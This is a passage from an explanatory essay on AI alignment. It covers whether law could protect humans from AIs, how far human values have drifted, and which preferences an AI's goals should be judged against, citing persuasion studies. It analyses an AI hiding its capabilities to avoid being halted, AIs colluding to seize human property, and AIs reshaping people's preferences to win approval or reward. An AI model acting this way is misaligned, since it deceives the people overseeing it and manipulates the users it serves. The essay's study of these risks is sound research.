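Another possibility, suggested by Grace's argument, is that AIs would enforce the law to protect themselves from one another. Even if they didn't care about humans, they might punish those who rob humans to avoid setting a precedent that robbery goes unpunished. Their penalties could also grow with AI capabilities, since the AIs imposing them would be growing more capable too. Most of Mohseni's results leave this possibility out because they treat AI as a single party.

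Mohseni is still right that the outcome depends on what the enforcers want. Grace's argument works only if they want a law without exceptions more than they want what humans own. That is a much weaker requirement than concern for human welfare, but an AI could lose this motive without any change in its final goals if it became confident that robbing humans would not leave it worse off.

### What could people find out early?

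The view that law can keep the peace between humans and AIs depends on several conditions, and people could start looking for signs of most of them while they still enforce the law themselves.

| What has to be true | What people could look for early |
|---|---|
| No AI or small group of AIs is stronger than all the others together | How computing power is divided, and whether copies of one model do most of the work |
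| AIs use the same law among themselves as with humans | Whether AI agents settle their disputes through contracts and courts that people also use |
| No obvious line separates humans from others the law protects | Whether new laws treat AIs as a separate class, and how many businesses and alliances include both |
| AIs can't make reliable deals that exclude humans | Whether models from rival developers collude in tests |
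| Humans own enough to live on without working | How many people hold capital, and how much |

AIs may hide how powerful they are. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an AI that cares about humans may have a reason to seem weaker. Suppose that being allowed to continue is worth 100 to an AI and that tests have a 60% chance of exposing the deception. Hiding its abilities then has an expected benefit of 40, so the AI will hide them if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than that. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on capability alone.

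Treating humans and AIs alike also conflicts with many safety measures. A law that lets people inspect AIs, limit their growth or switch them off makes the distinction between humans and AIs that Hanson and Grace want to blur. People may need such powers while they can't tell which AIs are safe, but AIs would then have less reason to see the law as theirs. Hanson and Grace don't say how to move from a law that grants these powers to one that treats humans and AIs alike.

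The most important condition is also the hardest to check, because an AI that obeys the law today may do so because people would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Its obedience is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if AIs were the judges and police. Researchers could test this on a small scale by letting AIs from different developers run a simulated economy in which a majority can vote to seize anyone's property. If Grace is right, AIs that expect to keep dealing with one another should mostly leave humans' property alone, but seize it more often when the humans are rich or easy to tell apart from AIs.

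## Which human preferences should an AI's goals be compared with, if they keep changing?

Models of bargaining and trade usually treat humanity as one party with clear preferences that don't change. But people disagree with one another, and later generations often want different things from earlier ones. An AI's goals might therefore be far from what people want today but close to what people will want in a century, or the reverse.

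### How far human values have moved

In 1981, 12% of British people told the World Values Survey, a recurring international study of attitudes, that homosexuality was justifiable. By 2022 the figure was 66%, according to King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries*. An AI built in 1981 to share the average Briton's morals, and never updated, would now disagree with most Britons about homosexuality.

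Countries' values haven't all converged. Among five Western countries covered by Our World in Data's *Homophobic attitudes have fallen in Western Europe and the United States*, the gap between the countries most and least disapproving of homosexuality shrank from 41 percentage points in 1984 to 22 in 2022. But *Worldwide divergence of values* compares answers to 40 questions and finds that countries moved apart on 27 of them. Hanson's *World Value Drift* notes that this study covers 406,185 people in 76 countries, and that homosexuality was among the questions on which countries diverged most. An AI that matched the world average on that question might share the views of very few people.

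There are alternatives to averaging people's opinions, but they have problems too. Suppose humanity consists of three equal groups that rank bodily welfare, human company and the creation of new kinds of mind. The first group ranks them in that order. The second puts company first, then new minds, then bodily welfare. The third puts new minds first, then bodily welfare, then company. Two groups prefer bodily welfare to company, two prefer company to new minds, and two prefer new minds to bodily welfare. Each group's ranking is consistent, but majority voting gives humanity as a whole a circular preference. Sornette and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that every voting rule based on rankings must violate at least one of a few reasonable-sounding conditions. They conclude that humanity has no single objective for an AI to share.

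### Hanson's strange descendants

Hanson thinks the changes so far are small compared with what is coming. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that humans can adopt very different cultures, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, two years would bring as much change as a century does now. People would then live alongside descendants who had very different values and more power. Hanson concludes that the future "was never going to be aligned", even without AI.

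He also thinks these changes come more from competition and chance than from people thinking harder about ethics. Differences in birth rates could cause such a change. Foresight Institute quotes his observation that some groups, such as the Hutterites, grow much faster than the people around them. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a population, doubles each generation while the rest of the population stays the same size, and passes its values on to its children. After seven generations it makes up 56%, so the majority holds different values than before, even though nobody has changed their mind.

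Surveys give this view some support. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, note that much of the change in public opinion comes from younger generations replacing older ones. Gay rights seem to be an exception, since many people changed their minds about them. And even when opinion changes through generational replacement, the new generation can still have good reasons for its views. Someone who grew up with openly gay classmates, for example, may know something that their grandparents didn't.

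Hanson asks why people fear AIs so much more than their own descendants, if those descendants will be so different anyway. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he suspects a prejudice he calls "othering", the habit of marking out a group for suspicion or domination because it is different. He grants some differences between ordinary change and a takeover by one rapidly improving AI. The AI would be made of metal and mathematics, though he doubts that this can matter much. It would supposedly change faster, though he finds that implausible. A single AI would also be less likely than a world of competing descendants to respect the property of people who had become obsolete.

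His forecast depends heavily on the fiftyfold acceleration. It is hard to see what could cause that acceleration except AI or something very like it, such as computer emulations of human brains. If so, both of the futures he compares include AI or something very like it. At the pace of the last forty years, human values would still change a great deal, but people would have much longer to argue about each change.

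### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith separates two claims in Hanson's argument. The first is that AIs will resemble us more than people fear, because they will fill jobs designed for humans and live under similar laws. Carlsmith thinks this claim needs more support, since an AI could be a good colleague without sharing its colleagues' values, and the law might not bind AIs that held most of the hard power.

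The other claim is that future humans will resemble us less than people hope. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates, but accepts the claim for the sake of argument. Suppose human values drift until our descendants create a world that we would find worthless, even if we understood it fully and thought about it carefully. Anyone who cares about the future would then have reason to worry about descendants as well as AIs. Hanson's argument would remove the prejudice by making people more afraid of their descendants rather than less afraid of AI.

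Hanson can reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have been given their own values. If we created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad too. He asks instead whether the *Greeks* would be glad, on reflection, that they had left us alone. Aristotle defended slavery. If good arguments could have persuaded him that it was wrong, then preventing later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. This makes change look much less threatening, but only if earlier people could come to accept later values by reflecting on them. Hanson can't use this defence if he denies that reflection has much to do with how values change.

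Carlsmith still feels uneasy about steering the values of future people. He points out that influencing which people come to exist isn't the same as brainwashing someone who already does, and needn't mean imposing today's opinions forever. We could try to make sure future people could reason well and then let them disagree with us, although somebody would have to decide what counted as reasoning well.

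### Is replacement by AI different from ordinary change?

A commenter on Hanson's post points out that his list of differences omits an important one, that all humans die in the AI scenario. Hanson asks how sure people are that their own descendants would never do the same. His doubt has some basis, since Sornette and colleagues note that several traditional societies facing chronic scarcity abandoned or killed some of their old people.

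But the young in those societies had a selfish reason to limit the practice, because they would one day be old themselves, whereas an AI will never become an old human. Children also grow up among the people they will replace, usually love some of them, and have bodies with the same needs. Hanson expects our distant descendants to redesign their minds and bodies, which would gradually remove some of these differences. For people alive today and their children, replacement by AI seems different in kind from ordinary change, but over many thousands of years it may differ mainly in speed and in who makes the decisions.

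The choice of comparison matters. Suppose three weights that add up to 1 describe what an agent cares about. The distance between two agents is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| | Bodily welfare | Human company | New kinds of mind | Distance from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People today | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| People in a century | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
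| The AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The preferences of people in a century are 0.8 away from those of people today, twice as far as they are from the AI's. If a project reduced bodily welfare by 2 units and increased new kinds of mind by 6, people today would value it at 0.1 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.6 and reject it. People in a century would value it at 2.4 and the AI at 3.8, so both would go ahead with it.

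Goals that are a small distance apart can still conflict seriously, so this supports Hanson less than it seems to. The weights don't specify *whose* bodily welfare counts. People in a century and the AI would compete for the same computers if the people wanted to use them to become new kinds of mind themselves and the AI wanted to fill them with minds of its own design.

Similar weights can also lead to very different treatment of humans. If the value of spending on each goal grows logarithmically, so that each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before, the AI will divide its resources in proportion to its weights and spend 20% on bodily welfare. If every unit adds the same amount, it will do best to spend everything on new kinds of mind and nothing on bodily welfare. The same arithmetic applies to people in a century, but they will presumably notice if they neglect their own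 bodies.

### What if the AI caused the change?

In the example, human preferences could have moved closer to the AI's because the AI influenced them. Suppose that without AI, people in a century would have had weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), at a distance of 1.0 from the AI's. Then only 0.2 of the fall in distance from 1.2 to 0.4 would have happened anyway, and the AI's influence accounts for the other 0.6. An AI that could move people all the way to its own weights would reduce the distance to zero without changing its goals. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a test of whether an AI satisfies the preferences people express can't distinguish an AI that respects their agency from one that has succeeded in shaping what they want.

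Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, measure influence by comparing how preferences develop when the AI acts with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. Nobody can observe the second case, so researchers would have to estimate it. Influence also isn't always bad, since people go to teachers and therapists partly to be changed.

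### How well can AI persuade people?

The best evidence so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

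| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this training didn't significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally it wrote 294 words per message to the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as closely associated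 with persuasion as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased donations by about 21p per person, while talking to fundraisers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased them by about 7p.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, a median of ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also found no lasting effect on willingness to donate. The experiments measured opinions about particular policies, which people can change without changing what they ultimately care about. If the AI convinced someone that a tax hurts the poor, they might stop supporting the tax but care about the poor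 as much as before.

The experiments show that AI can outperform the best human persuaders in a single text conversation, but not that it can move people's weights from 0.6 to 0.3. Many people now talk to chatbots every week, and nobody has measured how years of such conversations affect them. If values change mostly as new generations grow up, the influence of AI tutors and companions on children might matter more than any attempt to persuade adults.

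Persuasive AI can also correct mistaken beliefs. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

### Why an AI might change people to please them

The AIs in Hackenburg's experiments tried to persuade people because the researchers told them to. Carroll and colleagues show that an AI could have a reason to change people's preferences even if its only goal were to satisfy them.

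In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer and he rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, an AI that adds up Bob's ratings over three rounds gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by converting him. It gains more from converting him if it expects to interact with him for longer.

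Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it would harm him if he had started out believing conspiracy theories. The AI would keep feeding him the theories and try to win him back if he came to doubt them. Carroll's team calls this lock-in. Original preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

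Another option is to ask people afterwards whether they are happy with what the AI did. Hindsight often improves judgement, but converted Bob will say yes. Carroll and colleagues think training language models on human approval resembles this standard, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds.

We can't tell from the mathematics which changes are good. If the story were about a man who hates exercise until the AI talks him into it, the numbers could be identical, but most people would be glad that the AI had persuaded him. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgements shift over time. An AI should follow some of these changes, such as those from careful deliberation, and perhaps ignore others, so its designers need to know why each change happened.

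Carroll's team compares eight standards and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. The most cautious standard lets the AI act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. This is like a bargain between a person's present and possible future selves in which the AI does nothing unless they all agree. In the example with three weights, people today would veto the project that costs 2 units of bodily welfare. If its designers reduced that cost to 0.5, people today would value the project at 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and both generations would accept it. But no such compromise exists between Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer, so under this standard the AI couldn't help him.

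An AI can also make people's values adapt more slowly without trying to. Tomašev and colleagues model people whose personal assistants learn their values and reflect them back in conversation. Conditions keep changing, and in each period people close 5% of the gap between their values and those that would suit the new conditions. Without an assistant, their values end up 20 periods behind conditions. Each period, the assistant closes 10% of the gap between its picture of the user's values and the actual ones. If it pulls the user 10% of the way towards that picture each period, the lag grows to 40 periods. If it pulls them halfway, the lag grows to 120 periods.

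The assistant in this model is completely faithful to its user, and this does harm because its picture of the user is always a little out of date. Users don't notice because they and the assistant still agree. An assistant that learned faster would do less harm. At a learning rate of 50% and a pull of 10%, people would be only 24 periods behind. But the model assumes that adapting to new conditions is always good for people. If people were adapting to a dictatorship, an assistant that reminded them what they used to believe might help them.

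### Four standards and what they cost

No standard avoids all these problems. The table applies four standards to the original project, which reduces bodily welfare by 2 units and adds 6 units of new kinds of mind.

| Standard | Does the project pass? | Main cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | No | It can preserve opinions that people would have outgrown |
| Preferences on reflection | Nobody knows | Someone has to decide how the reflection should go |
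| Welfare | It depends on whether the new minds' welfare counts | It can justify overruling what people want |
| Basic bodily needs | Yes, if people stay healthy enough | It permits a comfortable prison |

Current preferences have the great practical advantage that people can state them, vote on them and complain when an AI ignores them. They also belong to the people who would have to consent to any agreement. But if the world had permanently adopted this standard in 1981, an AI might still be enforcing the opinions British people held then.

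If the standard is what people would prefer on reflection, Aristotle could change his mind about slavery. This standard is hard to use because an AI would have to predict what people would conclude under conditions that never occur, and people might still disagree after reflecting. If the AI also supplied the information and arguments, it could steer their conclusions. Participants in Hackenburg's study felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, so feeling well informed is a poor check against such steering.

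The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Tomašev and colleagues discuss, suggests that a person should give some weight to their past, present and future values. This is a reasonable compromise when the future values arise independently of the AI. In this example, the AI has influenced the people living in a century. Averaging their weights with those of people today gives (0.45, 0.25, 0.3), so the project scores 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 and passes. Without the AI's influence, the average would have been (0.55, 0.3, 0.15), and the project would have failed with a score of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. The AI could therefore get its project approved by changing the values of the people who will judge it.

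Welfare is less open to this kind of manipulation, at least if it involves more than feeling satisfied. In another of Carroll's examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily, but it soothes her worries about her health instead because that is easier, leaving her content but still ill. But people disagree about what makes a life go well almost as much as they disagree about politics, and an AI that was sure of its own theory could override people's wishes for what it believed was their own good.

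Basic bodily needs are the hardest of the four for an AI to change by persuasion, because no argument can reduce someone's need for oxygen. Sornette and colleagues think morality varies enormously with circumstances, but they make an exception for avoiding suffering because it rests on biology that humans share with many other species. However, bodily needs are too narrow to be the whole standard, since a well-kept prisoner has enough food, warmth and medical care. These needs work best as a minimum that no later change of opinion can remove, with another standard for everything above it. Even the minimum could change if people altered their bodies or uploaded their minds.

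The choice of standard also affects any comparison with the pre-AI baseline. People a century from now might sincerely say they are much better off than their ancestors, while living in a world those ancestors would have considered a disaster.

### Could a far more capable AI make sense of our wishes?

All four standards assume that an AI could apply human ideas to the options in front of it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer doubts that this holds for an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. He imagines humans devoted to ants and writes short memoirs for them.

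In the first case, the humans help only in ways ants would recognise. They build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can't help when one strikes the colonies. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to be speared. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they can't grasp what an anteater farm is.

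In later memoirs, the humans act under safeguards. One group may study whatever it likes but may take only actions that ants can recognise. It discovers that a fungus is killing the ants, so it leads infected ants away from the nest. It isn't allowed to make a fungicide, and many colonies die. Another group may do anything except alter the anthill, which is sacred. It fills the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth, and never finds out whether the ants would have liked to see other planets.

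The last group tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer isn't sure the question has an answer, since an ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant. The Council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be relying on the humans' idea of a good life rather than the ants'.

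This is a serious problem for preferences on reflection, which work only if the person is still recognisably the same after reflecting. It matters less if AI doesn't get so far ahead. People can use language, learn from one another and ask for explanations, so perhaps an AI could explain most of its options to someone patient enough. Conitzer finds it hard to be confident of this, because people still struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively after a century of trying. Current models predict people's choices between life stories rather well, but those stories describe kinds of life that people already understand.

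Bodily needs are the easiest standard to apply when an AI understands far more than people do. The humans didn't have to ask the ants whether the fungus was bad for them, and an AI could find out what keeps people alive without knowing what they would think of an option they can't imagine. People could also tell an AI not to pursue any option it couldn't yet explain to them. In the ants' case, that rule would prevent the anteater farms, but it would also rule out the fungicide.
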